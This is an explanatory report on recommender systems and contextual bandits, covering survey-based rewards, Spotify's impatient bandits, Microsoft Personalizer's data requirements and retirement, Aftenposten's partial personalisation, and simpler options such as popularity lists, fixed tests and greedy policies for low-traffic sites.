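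Platforms can use surveys to ask people directly what interests them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey of randomly chosen viewers about how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the good matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

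Few operators can survey on that scale, and even a large platform has to predict the answers of everyone who wasn't asked. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Several participants said that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so it is hard to tell a good item from an excellent one. A smaller service may get hardly any answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with a news research platform's weekly surveys, although the team had tried to keep them short.

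The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers each. A model that used people's past activity to predict whether they would return the next day was right 78% of the time. Adding answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

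This again compares different users, and loyal users may say they will return and then do so whatever the system shows them. The model accounts for 28 days of past activity, but probably not for all of their loyalty. The researchers' 14-day A/B test, which used predicted answers to adjust the ranking, is better evidence. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The result concerns return rather than satisfaction, since people can expect to return out of habit to an app they don't much like. "Was this video worth your time?" seems closer to satisfaction, even though it predicts return less well.

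Return visits are slow to measure. According to participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, a change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily users. Seven- and 14-day tests can therefore miss much of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a short-video recommender on questionnaire answers and reports that both satisfaction and watch time rose. It interprets these gains as lasting value to users, but its tests ran for a week.

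Teams can also make a proxy less reliable by optimizing for it. One workshop participant imagined a team noticing that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the team then sends everybody a notification on the seventh day, more people will open the app that day, but they won't necessarily have formed a habit.

### Impatient bandits

Waiting for the real outcome avoids these problems but slows learning. If Spotify wants to know how often people return to a new podcast in the two months after discovering it, it must wait 60 days for a complete answer, and by then the podcast is no longer new. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns from each day of listening as it arrives. The reward is the number of days, out of the 59 days after discovery, on which a listener returns to the show. The paper calls a show's average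 reward its stickiness.

The method has four steps:

1. It uses older shows with complete records to learn how listening usually changes from day to day, and how well a show's early days predict its later ones.
2. For a new show, it records whether each listener returned on each day so far, and leaves the future days blank.
3. It combines these partial records with the pattern from older shows, which gives an estimate of the new show's stickiness and a range of uncertainty.
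4. It uses Thompson sampling on these ranges to choose which show to recommend.

With a single early measurement, such as the average number of listening days in the first week, the third step becomes

new estimate = old estimate + c / (s² + v/n) × (early listening − expected early listening)

Here c is the covariance between early listening and stickiness across older shows, s² is the variance of early listening between shows, v is the variance between listeners to the same show, and n is the number of listeners.

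Suppose older shows averaged one listening day in the first week and a stickiness of 3.5, with c = 0.48, s² = 0.16 and v = 2.25. A new show averages 1.5 days in its first week. If it has 20 listeners, its estimated stickiness rises from 3.5 to 4.4. If it has 2,000 listeners, the estimate rises to 5.0, because the early average is less likely to be due to chance.

Because c describes a relationship between shows, the method can avoid the marketplace's mistake. If shows with a busy first week had tended to do worse over two months, c would be negative and a busy first week would lower the estimate. However, learning c requires data on many past arms. McDonald and colleagues had 200 older shows to learn from, while the marketplace had five messages.

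On Spotify's data, eight days of listening explained half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and a month explained 95%. In a simulation of 180 days of recommendations, a bandit that learned only from whether people returned on the second day did well for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. A bandit that waited for complete records chose shows with almost no information for the first two months. The impatient bandit did nearly as well as one that had the complete records immediately.

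The impatient bandit's advantage depends on the historical data. In an extended version of the work, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) replaced the patterns learned from older shows with uninformative starting assumptions. The impatient bandit then did about as badly as the one that waited.

Zhang and colleagues also report a live test on Spotify's home page, in a row of podcasts that are new to the listener. Spotify scored each show by multiplying the chance that the listener would try it by the number of days they were expected to play it over the next 60 days if they did. A show that 4% of people try and then play on three days scores 0.12, so it ranks below one that only 2.5% try but then play on six days, which scores 0.15. Spotify ranked shows this way for both groups in the test. For the control group, it estimated listening days only from people who had discovered a show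 at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. For the treatment group, it also used partial records.

For recently released shows, the treatment group listened over 50% more per recommendation seen, measured over 60 days. Across the whole row, listening days per recommendation rose by 7%, while slightly fewer recommendations led people to try a show. An operator that judged the change by first plays alone would have rejected it. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations. However, the tested version did no deliberate exploration and ranked shows by their average estimates, so the test supports the early predictions but not the use of Thompson sampling.

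Long-term listening isn't the same as satisfaction either. A podcast that someone plays every night to fall asleep would score 59, while a three-part documentary that they loved and finished in three days would score 2.

### Fairness and explanations built on a bad reward

Merit-based exposure is only as fair as the reward used to measure merit. Suppose a marketplace divides its promotional messages between sellers A and B in proportion to merit. Seller A gets 62% of the messages if merit is the click rate but 42% if it is the purchase rate, and seller B gets the rest. Collecting more clicks would make the click-based shares more precise, but it wouldn't make them fairer.

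An operator can check a reward on a random share of its messages by comparing quick and slow outcomes across sellers. This works better with many sellers than with five messages. With 200 sellers and enough messages for each, even a rank correlation of −0.2 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

A system that optimises a better long-term reward can still be unfair. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) proposes learning how much weight to give clicks, diversity and fairness to maximise a long-term outcome such as user retention. If that outcome is retention, fairness counts only as far as it helps keep users. If buyers return just as often when small sellers get no exposure, the best weight on fairness may be zero. An operator that thinks it owes sellers a fair share of exposure should therefore make that share a requirement.

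An explanation can be trustworthy even when the reward is bad, if it describes the reward accurately. "We sent you this because people like you often open it" could accurately describe a system that maximises clicks, and it lets the user judge how much the recommendation is worth. "We think you'll love this" is a claim about satisfaction, which clicks don't support.

Some systems also choose their explanations by reward, as Spotify's Bart does using streams. Rewarding return visits instead might not make the explanations clearer. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that transparency affects whether people keep using a platform. One platform did see gains from telling people who else had clicked on an item, but it attributed them to the message's social appeal. To find out whether an explanation helps people understand a recommendation, an operator has to test their understanding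 directly.

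## Microsoft's Personalizer: what a ready-made bandit asked of its customers

Spotify, Kiva and the marketplace all had staff who could build a bandit and check its results. Microsoft sold a bandit as an online service, Azure Personalizer, to companies without such staff. It advertised that customers could add the service to a website with two API calls (automated requests from one program to another), with "no machine learning expertise required", but its instructions were more demanding. The instructions are still useful, although the service's retirement date has passed, because few companies publish how much data a bandit needs.

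Microsoft had first tried the approach on its own news site, MSN.com, where clicks rose by 26% after a contextual bandit began personalising articles in January 2016, according to two of its researchers, Agarwal and Langford. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the system they built for such uses, the Decision Service, in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. Personalizer ran on the same open-source learning software, Vowpal Wabbit, according to Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer*.

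### How one decision worked

Suppose a news site has ten articles and wants to choose one to lead its front page. With Personalizer, each visit went through these steps:

1. The site sent a Rank call. This listed the ten articles with facts about each, such as topic and length, and facts about the context, such as the time of day and the visitor's device.
2. Personalizer returned the article to show, along with the probability it had given to each of the ten. In a share of calls that the customer set, it explored.
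3. The site showed the article and sent an Activate call once it was sure that the visitor had seen the page.
4. The site worked out how well the choice had done, using its own rules, and sent a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Personalizer matched the reward to the original call and updated its model.

If the reward did not arrive within a waiting time that the customer chose, Personalizer recorded a default reward, usually zero. Without the third step, the Activate call, an article so far down the page that the visitor never scrolled to it would therefore count as a failure. According to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, Personalizer logged rewards that arrived after the waiting time but did not learn from them. A customer that cared about purchases made within 30 days therefore had to choose, like the marketplace, between a long wait and a quick proxy.

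Personalizer trained one shared model for all of a customer's users, so it could learn only patterns that held across people. Microsoft's *Where and how to use Personalizer* gives the example of suggesting a first pizza from a menu of 20, which works because people in similar situations order similar things. A shared model would not work for suggesting which contact to call for help with childcare, because one person's choice of "Grandma" doesn't help predict anyone else's.

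### The data that Microsoft asked for

| What the customer needed | Microsoft's guideline |
|---|---|
| Options in each call | Fewer than 50 |
| Facts about the context | At least 5 |
| Facts about each option | At least 5 |
| Uses | At least 500 a day |
| Rewards before the ranking becomes useful | A few thousand |
| History for offline evaluation | At least 100,000 interactions |

At 500 uses a day, collecting a few thousand rewards takes a week or so, but collecting 100,000 interactions takes 200 days. A few thousand rewards may be enough for the model to start putting better options first. The longer history lets the customer estimate from the log whether another policy would have done better, which requires more data because those estimates vary widely when propensities are small.

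The limit of 50 options exists for the same reason. If a system explores 20% of the time and spreads that evenly over 50 options, each option other than the favourite has a 0.4% chance of being shown. At 500 uses a day, each would get two views, compared with ten if there were only ten options. Microsoft advised customers whose models learned slowly to try sending fewer than ten options for a while.

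Because of this limit, Personalizer also could not replace a recommender for a large catalogue. Microsoft suggested using a separate recommendation engine to reduce, for example, 500,000 products to 20, and letting Personalizer choose among those. As with Bart, items that the earlier step left out got no exposure.

Microsoft offered these numbers as guidelines, and the published successes came from customers with much more traffic. The Decision Service served thousands of requests a second at MSN. On one section of the home page it got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering over two weeks, and on a section with ten times the traffic it got 5.3% more. At the publisher Complex, which had about 35,000 events a day, or 70 times Microsoft's minimum, it beat the editors by over 30%. At TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements in apps, it earned 18% more revenue than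 an epsilon-greedy bandit without context. This comparison is the most informative because the old system already explored, so the main difference between the two was context. An application that answered technical support questions had few events, and only preliminary results when Agarwal and colleagues wrote.

A site whose content changes quickly needs even more traffic. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and then stopped updating it. On the second day it earned 73% as many clicks as a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. On a news site, a history that took 200 days to collect would mostly describe articles that people no longer read. In another replay, the bandit overtook the editors after about 65,000 interactions. A site would reach that number in about a minute at 1,000 requests a second, or in 130 days at 500 a day.

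### Apprentice mode

A new Personalizer model was untrained, so its first choices would have been close to random. Apprentice mode kept users from seeing those choices. The customer's website kept making its own decisions and reported them through the same calls, with its own choice listed first. Personalizer always returned that first option, so users noticed no change, and it trained its model to predict the website's choices. Once the model matched the existing system 60–80% of the time, Microsoft recommended switching to online mode, in which Personalizer made the choices.

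This was a useful way to check that the customer had connected the service correctly. If the model could not learn to copy a rule that the website already followed, the customer was probably sending the wrong facts or failing to send rewards. Editors' choices were an exception, because they may depend on judgements that the data don't describe.

But apprentice mode could not show whether a bandit would do better because, like a fixed popularity list, it produced no data on the alternatives. Microsoft acknowledged that the model could never outperform the existing system in this mode and that an A/B test during it "has no value". An 80% match showed only that Personalizer could approximate the company's existing system.

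Customers could also replay old records through apprentice mode. Microsoft estimated that reaching a 60–80% match might take about 50,000 past events. It also suggested that a customer who had not reached that match within two weeks might be sending too little data. At the minimum of 500 uses a day, a customer would collect 7,000 events in two weeks. Collecting 50,000 in that time would require about 3,600 uses a day, so many small customers would probably have found this stage slow.

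### What Personalizer left to its customers

The customer chose the reward, and Personalizer maximised it whatever the consequences. Microsoft warned that rewarding the percentage of a video watched would favour short videos, and that rewarding shares on social media could promote inflammatory posts. The company advised customers to try several rewards offline first, as Lee and colleagues do for notifications.

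Customers were also responsible for fairness. Microsoft suggested reviewing any existing models whose outputs went into Personalizer, for example with FairLearn, a fairness toolkit. That would help catch a customer segment based on a stereotype, but not one supplier's products getting nearly all the views. Personalizer also had no setting for a minimum share of views.

A customer could still have guaranteed a minimum share by controlling which options it sent. Suppose a shop wants small sellers to get at least 10% of a slot. In a random tenth of visits, it sends Personalizer only small sellers' products, and Personalizer picks the most promising of them. The propensity, which is the logged probability of the choice, is then correct for the list sent. If the shop instead swaps in a small seller's product after Personalizer has chosen, the log would pair that product with the wrong probability.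 Microsoft told customers who overrode a choice, for example for safety reasons, to exclude that event from training, even if they had used Personalizer's second-best option.

### The closure

Microsoft stopped customers from creating new Personalizer services on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the product's retirement for 1 October 2026, according to its *Personalizer frequently asked questions*. Its *Ending Support in 2026* lists the same retirement date. Microsoft does not appear to have published a further notice after that date, so the evidence that the service closed is this schedule, which Microsoft repeated consistently for three years.

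Microsoft did not offer a hosted replacement for Personalizer. In notices on its support pages, it recommends learning-loop, an open-source project that customers have to run themselves. Thevaril asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*, which Microsoft service could replace Personalizer in a website's "Recommended articles" section. A Microsoft employee pointed to instructions for moving to Azure Machine Learning, a general platform for building models. Neither suggestion is a like-for-like substitute for a company that bought Personalizer to avoid building models.

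Microsoft also scheduled the end of its other recommendation service, Intelligent Recommendations, for 31 March 2026. It attributed the decision to a change of strategy with "the onset of the copilot era" and said it had no equivalent to offer. An operator using any hosted service can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the log, with the context, options, choice, propensity and reward for each decision, so that it can train and evaluate a successor on that data.

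### What a team has to build without it

Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service because earlier projects, each with its own code, kept failing in ways that were hard to trace. They write that the work was "subtle enough that correct implementation eluded most developers". The table lists the parts of such a system. The skills listed are estimates, and the sizes and costs come from the Decision Service unless stated otherwise.

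| Part | Skill needed | Known size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging with propensities | Software engineer with access to the live site | About 5,000 lines of code; 4.9% more processor time per request at MSN |
| Joining late rewards | Data engineer | 45 lines of query code on a paid streaming service |
| Matching live and offline features | Data engineer, with help from whoever owns the data | Several weeks for one feature at TrackRevenue |
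| Training and updating the model | Machine learning engineer | About 3,200 lines of code; one processor core was enough for each live customer |
| Offline evaluation | Data scientist | Staff time; at least 100,000 logged interactions by Microsoft's later guideline |
| Monitoring | Engineer who can respond to alerts | Staff time |
| Fairness audit | Data scientist, and managers who can decide what is fair | Staff time; not part of the Decision Service |

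The computing can be cheap. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a blog post about the open-source version, put the basic running cost at about $0.20 an hour, or $1,750 a year. That price is years old and excludes staff, who would cost far more.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from common mistakes using a day of MSN data, training on 80% of it and testing on the rest. With clean data, the performance they predicted in training was within 5% of test performance. They then introduced one fault at a time.

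When the system chooses an article, it has to record the propensity, which is the probability it gave that article, because other software may change the page afterwards. MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story in place, and if the log pairs their article with the bandit's propensity, the weights are wrong. Overriding 10% of choices this way made predicted and tested performance differ by a factor of three. The difference was a factor of 8.7 when the model's inputs included the system's own choice, which does not exist until after the decision. The Decision Service also saved the model's version and derived each random draw from the event's identifier, so that engineers could rerun any decision exactly.

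**Late rewards.** Clicks arrive quickly, but the system has to wait to learn that a visitor did not click. If it learns from clicks as they arrive, it will overrate whatever people click fastest. To avoid this, it should hold every decision for the same time (ten minutes at MSN) before using it for training. Letting clicks on two popular articles into training early inflated predicted performance by a factor of 1.3. The system must also store decisions while it waits, but a small site has few of them. With 500 uses a day and a 30-day wait, it would store 15,000 at any time.

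Engineers at Spotify had to make Bart's training code and live code process every input identically, and the Decision Service's customers had the same difficulty. A visitor's reading history may change between the visit and the training run, and replacing it with default values in 20% of the training data produced a discrepancy of 1.2. Removing visitors' demographic details produced a discrepancy of 2.4. At TrackRevenue, the problem came from a single set of click statistics, which the company calculated differently over time, and the researchers learned the details only piecemeal. Saving the inputs themselves at the moment of choice, instead of a reference to a database, prevents the mismatch for logged data, but a team still has to reproduce any statistic it wants to calculate in a new way.

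The margin of error in an offline evaluation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pN), where N is the number of logged decisions and p is the lowest propensity of any option. Sending ten options instead of 50 raises p fivefold, which improves precision as much as five times the traffic would. Reducing exploration from 30% to 10%, which Microsoft gave as an example of a sensible schedule, triples the number of decisions that later evaluations need for the same precision. A good log can replace many live tests. The team at Complex used data from a simple epsilon-greedy policy to compare other exploration methods, learning rates and inputs, and found a better combination without running another experiment.

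A bandit can fail without anyone noticing. If a change to the website breaks the code that sends rewards, every decision gets the default reward of zero, and the model is trained as if visitors disliked everything. An alert on the share of decisions that receive a reward would catch this. It is also worth comparing the bandit continuously with a simple policy, such as always showing the editors' first choice, and switching back if the bandit does worse. The Decision Service could make that comparison from its log within seconds, although its customers had planned automatic alerts but not yet added them.

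To audit provider fairness, a team can count each supplier's views from the log, if the log records who supplied each item. Consumer fairness is harder to audit because the team must know which users belong to which groups. Agreeing on a definition of fairness may take most of the effort, since Kiva's employees held at least four different ideas of it.

### Open-source libraries and hosted services

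Several tools now cover parts of this list.

| Tool | What it does | Minimum traffic or price | Fairness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowpal Wabbit | Exploration, training and offline evaluation | Free to use; no set minimum | None built into the Decision Service |
| MABWiser and Mab2Rec | Bandit algorithms, and recommendation lists built on them | Free to use; no set minimum | Yes, through the companion library Jurity |
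| Amazon Personalize | Hosted recommendations from a whole catalogue | No minimum fee; free allowance for two months | None in Amazon's introduction |
| Firebase personalisation | Hosted choice between settings in an app | Best with 10,000 users and over 1,000 events a week | None in Google's guidance |

Vowpal Wabbit is the closest replacement for Personalizer, which ran on it. It includes several exploration methods and can estimate a policy's performance from logged data. The operator still has to write the code that logs choices, matches them with rewards and serves the results.

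The investment company Fidelity publishes the Python libraries MABWiser and Mab2Rec. Kadıoğlu and Kleynhans, in *Building Higher-Order Abstractions from the Components of Recommender Systems* (2024), designed Mab2Rec for data scientists who know machine learning but are not recommender specialists, and report that a large financial company uses it to recommend articles. A few lines of code train a bandit on a file of users, items and rewards. The *Mab2Rec* documentation shows how to compare the result with a popularity list and with random choice, which any team should do before going further. The basic file has no column for propensities, so a team should log these separately. Operators also have to deploy the model themselves.

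Jurity, which Fidelity also publishes, can test whether each item reaches two groups of users equally often. If a system recommends a savings guide to 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75 and the difference is 10 percentage points. This measures consumer fairness, but it can flag a gap that only reflects users' preferences. Jurity does not divide exposure between suppliers, though one of its diversity measures compares different users' lists and would at least reveal a system that shows everyone the same few artists.

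Kadıoğlu and Kleynhans mention that a standard form of Thompson sampling for linear models could give different results when rerun, and that researchers had overlooked this for more than ten years. Fidelity's version includes a fix.

Amazon Personalize, another hosted service, learns from records of what users clicked or bought and recommends items from the whole catalogue, so it could supply the shortlist that Microsoft's Personalizer needed. AWS's *What is Amazon Personalize?* describes a free monthly allowance of 180,000 recommendation requests, 100 hours of training and 20 GB of data processing for two months, after which customers pay for what they use. The allowance covers about 6,000 requests a day.

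Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, can choose the value of a setting for each user, such as a game's difficulty or an advertisement's position. Google recommends at least 10,000 users and more than 1,000 events a week. An event is the outcome the developer wants, such as a purchase. This recommendation is stricter than it looks next to Microsoft's 500 uses a day, because Microsoft counted decisions. If 2% of decisions lead to a purchase, 1,000 purchases a week require 50,000 decisions, or over 7,000 a day.

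None of these tools is designed to write explanations for users. Personalizer showed its customers which inputs mattered most, and an operator could have used that list when drafting the disclosure that Article 27 requires. Amazon's ready-made recommenders come closest to an explanation for each row. One of them is built to find items for a row headed "Customers who viewed X also viewed", so the heading describes, at least roughly, how the items were chosen.

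## When a small organisation should use something simpler

The tools that remain after Personalizer can provide the algorithm, but it has to learn from visits to the operator's own site. A site with little traffic may wait months for results when an editor's list or a single test would have produced equally good ones sooner.

### What 500 visits a day can show

Suppose a museum's website gets 500 visits a day, the minimum that Microsoft suggested for Personalizer, and features one of ten items at the top of its home page. If it chooses the item using epsilon-greedy with 10% random exploration, it gets 50 random views a day, or five for each item.

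To measure a click rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the museum needs about this many views:

1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a 5% click rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,825 views of an item. At five views a day, the museum would need a year to collect them, and by then it will have replaced most of its items.

The favourite item gets 455 views a day and passes 1,825 in just over four days. After a month it has about 13,650 views, while each of the other nine has about 150. If one of those nine has a true click rate of 5%, it will get seven or eight clicks on average, and its measured rate could easily be between 1.5% and 8.5%. So the museum soon has a good estimate of the favourite's click rate but can hardly tell whether one of the others would do better.

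Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound method would spread the views more sensibly, but the museum would still need weeks to collect enough data on every item. Even if it showed all ten items equally often, each would need more than five weeks to reach 1,825 views.

This standard is stricter than a bandit needs, because showing an item with a 5% click rate instead of one with 6% loses only one click per hundred views. Larger differences show up faster. About 140 views of each item are enough to tell 5% from 15%, which takes four weeks if each item gets five views a day. But a bandit also gains little when the differences are small. Replacing a 5% item with a 6% one would bring the museum five more clicks a day, which may not justify several weeks of an engineer's time.

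A fixed test of two items needs about 8,000 views per item for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 6%. The museum could finish that test in about a month, but testing all ten items to the same standard would take more than five months.

### A newspaper that personalised a fifth of its ranking

Some organisations with far more traffic also do without deliberate exploration. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper with 700,000 daily users. For 34 days from the end of November 2023, about 58,000 subscribers saw either the usual front page or a partly personalised one on their phones.

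Editors kept control in both versions. They placed the first four articles by hand, and three or four more further down. They also decided which articles the ranking could draw on, gave each one a news value when they published it, and could override the rules. A formula filled up to 90% of the remaining places. It gave each article three scores from 0 to 100 and combined them with these weights:

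| Score | Usual page | Personalised page |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity (recent clicks) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Recency and news value | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Past click rate on the front page | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Predicted relevance to this reader | – | 0.20 |

Suppose a celebrity story scores 90, 60 and 70 on the first three, and a story about schools scores 60, 80 and 60. On the usual page, the celebrity story ranks higher, with 77.5 points against 65. For a reader whose relevance scores are 10 for celebrities and 90 for schools, the personalised totals are 64 and 70, so the schools story ranks higher. Since relevance can add at most 20 points, a big story still reaches nearly everyone.

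Readers of the personalised page clicked 60.1% of the articles they saw, against 52.4% for the control group. Most of that rise came from readers scrolling past fewer articles, as each saw 11.7% fewer and clicked only 1.2% more. They did not abandon more articles straight after opening them, which suggests that misleading headlines didn't cause the extra clicks.

The personalised group also saw 245 different articles a day, against 142 for the control group, and the share of clicks that went to popular articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. Some of this difference would be expected with any personalisation, because everyone in the control group got the same ranking. Holzleitner and colleagues tested only one set of weights and did not measure whether fewer subscribers cancelled. Aftenposten has since adopted the personalised version.

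A small site would have too few clicks to copy Aftenposten's relevance score. Aftenposten's model learns from 21 days of subscribers' clicks and ignores articles with fewer than 100 clicks. The museum, with 500 visits a day and a 5% click rate, collects about 525 clicks in 21 days, so at most five items could qualify. But it could use the rest of the design, because the other three scores need no personal data and one person could calculate them in a spreadsheet.

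### Popularity and editorial lists

Holzleitner and colleagues reviewed two decades of live tests of news recommenders, including a competition between researchers' algorithms on real news sites, and found that simple methods based on popularity and recency were often hard to beat. At Forbes.com, researchers compared 20 models over five months. The best raised the click rate to 1.4%, from about 1% with a popularity list that favoured recent clicks, but it needed outside knowledge from Wikipedia and a new statistical adjustment. The same gain would bring the museum two more clicks a day.

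The list should rank items by clicks per view, because a count of clicks rewards items for having been shown more. It should also guard against lucky newcomers. One way is to score each item as

(clicks + 5) / (views + 100)

which is the average of a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(5, 95). An item with one click in ten views has a raw rate of 10%, well above an established item with 60 clicks in 1,000 views. With the adjustment they score 5.5% and 5.9%, so the established item stays ahead until the newcomer has more evidence behind it.

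Popularity lists are weakest on provider fairness, because they create the same feedback loop as other recommenders that never explore. Editors can break this loop by featuring new items before anyone has clicked them and setting aside places for suppliers who get little attention. But their choices depend on their own tastes and take time every week.

Both kinds of list are easy to explain. The label "Most read this week" fully and accurately describes how the site chose the items, and "Chosen by our curators" is nearly as good.

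### Similar items

Recommending items similar to the one on screen works better for large catalogues. One common way to find them is collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in what people choose, for example that readers of one article tend to read another (Raza, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems*). It struggles with new items and sparse data. A shop with 200 products has 19,900 possible pairs, and on a quiet site most of them will never occur in the same visit.

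Content-based methods compare the items, so they can recommend an item from the day it appears. A simple version counts the words in each item and compares the counts using the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the counts of "budget", "school" and "football" are (2, 1, 0) in one article, (1, 1, 0) in a second and (0, 1, 3) in a third. The cosine similarity of the first two is 3/(√5 × √2), or 0.95, while that of the first and third is 0.14. Modern text models replace the word counts with lists of numbers that also capture meaning. Even the software company Autodesk represents the items on its website by their text and a few facts about them. Its engineers found that they did not need to learn a separate code for each item (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026, *From Sessions to Serving*).

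A site can work out all the lists once, when it publishes an item, and the label "Similar to this article" is accurate because the site chooses the items by similarity. But the method ignores quality, and an unusual item may not appear on any list. The operator can count how many lists each item is on and add any missing items to a list.

A label giving the reason for a recommendation may not bring in more clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 24-day test at Blendle, a Dutch news service whose surveyed users wanted reasons for recommendations. People did not open more articles when Blendle added reasons, although the reasons may not have been prominent enough. The reason to include an accurate label is honesty, and simple methods can provide one with almost no extra work.

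### A fixed test

A fixed test suits a lasting choice, such as which of two layouts to use. *Test & Roll* (2018) compares Thompson sampling with a short test followed by showing the winner to everyone. In its website example, the short test loses 0.22% of the conversions that the better version would have earned, and Thompson sampling loses 0.03%. Unlike a finished test, a bandit can recover from misleading early results. But the paper finds the short test attractive once the operator considers the work of building an algorithm that keeps adjusting into the website.

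The test can also be shorter than textbooks recommend, because the aim is to choose well rather than to prove a difference. If the museum shows each of two versions to 5,000 visitors, the test takes 20 days. With true click rates of 5% and 6%, the museum picks the better version about 98.6% of the time. It loses 50 clicks during the test and, on average, about 24 more over the rest of the year because it might choose the wrong version. The total is 0.7% of the year's possible clicks. If the choice matters for only two months, a test of four days per version would lose fewer clicks.

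Both versions should run at the same time, because comparing this month's version with last month's can mislead. Click rates on live sites vary a good deal from one period to another, as *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) warns.

After a fixed test, everyone gets the same page, so there is little to explain. The losing item then gets no views, so the test does nothing for provider fairness. This makes it better for choosing wording or layout than for choosing between suppliers.

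### A labelled slot for neglected items

The museum could let its editors fill the main slot and add a second slot that shows a random item on every visit. Kiva applied the same idea at a larger scale with its row of neglected loans, as did Google with the reserved slots in its video test.

If every visitor sees the second slot, each of the ten items gets 50 random views a day, ten times as many as epsilon-greedy gave them, and the main slot never has to show a random pick. Some visitors may not scroll down to the second slot, and an item's click rate there will probably be lower than at the top. The museum can still compare the items with one another and move any that clearly do better to the main slot.

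The slot guarantees items exposure regardless of their past performance, as a minimum share does. The label "Picked at random from everything on this month" is true for every item in the slot. Each item shown also had a known one-in-ten chance (its propensity) of being drawn, so the log can be used for off-policy evaluation.

For a catalogue of 200 items, the slot would give each one about 2.5 views a day. That is too few to measure an item's appeal within a season, but it would give items that might otherwise get no views over 900 a year each. If only some items need the extra views, the operator can restrict the draw to the least-viewed half, and should change the label to match.

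### Bandits that do not explore on purpose

An organisation that wants personal recommendations can also use a greedy policy, which always shows the item with the highest predicted reward for that visitor. In the earlier examples, a greedy policy that ignored context got stuck on the wrong item. When the policy uses context, differences between visitors can prevent this by leading it to show other items.

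Suppose the museum records whether each visitor prefers music (+1) or history (−1), and predicts interest in a concert by multiplying this number by a weight. The true weight is 0.5, but after an unlucky start the estimate is −0.5. If every other item has a prediction of 0, the system will show the concert to history lovers, whose prediction is (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5, and not to music lovers, whose prediction is −0.5. The history lovers ignore it, so the estimate rises, and once it passes zero the music lovers start to see the concert.

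Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turn this into a theorem. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for every direction u

smallest eigenvalue of E[X Xᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀ > 0

where X is the list of facts about a random visitor and the term 1(…) keeps only the visitors on one side of a dividing line. In words, wherever the line falls, each side must contain visitors who still vary in every respect. With two items, the current estimates always draw such a line, so each item keeps reaching a varied share of visitors and its weights converge to the truth. The greedy policy's regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of visitors, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the result. When the data are diverse enough,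 the greedy policy almost matches the best possible regret rate on the same problem.

The condition fails when items also have a general appeal that is the same for everyone. If bad luck makes the concert look poor for all visitors, the policy stops showing it and never corrects the estimate. When Bastani and colleagues added a constant term for general appeal to simulations with 10,000 visitors and two items, the greedy policy went from the lowest regret of any method to very poor results. Real items differ in general appeal, so few sites are likely to meet the condition exactly. The policy also does worse as the number of items grows.

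Greedy-First starts without exploration and checks whether each item is still reaching varied visitors. For each item, it adds up X Xᵀ over the visitors who saw it, where X is the list of facts about a visitor, and finds the smallest eigenvalue of the total. If that is below λ₀t/4 after t visitors, the algorithm switches to an ordinary bandit. For example, if the facts are "on a phone" and "on a computer", and 100 phone users but no computer users have seen an item, the total has 100 and 0 on its diagonal. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore 0 and the check fails. The operator can then explore the item or drop it. In the simulations without diversity, Greedy-First switched in 69 or 139 of 1,000 runs, depending on how much prior information the other algorithms had, and it had the lowest regret.

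*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) is the broadest empirical test. It converted more than 500 classification data sets into bandit problems by treating each label as an arm and revealing only whether the chosen label was right. RegCB, which includes LinUCB as a special case, did best overall, and the greedy policy was a close second. On 330 data sets with fixed settings, the greedy policy had 54 more significant wins than losses against epsilon-greedy, and trailed RegCB by 7 on the same measure. With outcomes recorded as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0, it trailed RegCB by 64, so the result depends on a detail that a small team could easily get wrong.

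The greedy policy could struggle to find good choices on small data sets, and the theory behind it usually assumes an initial period of random choices. Its logs are also poorly suited to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how other policies would perform. Bietti and colleagues found that random exploration lowered performance in most cases but made these estimates much better.

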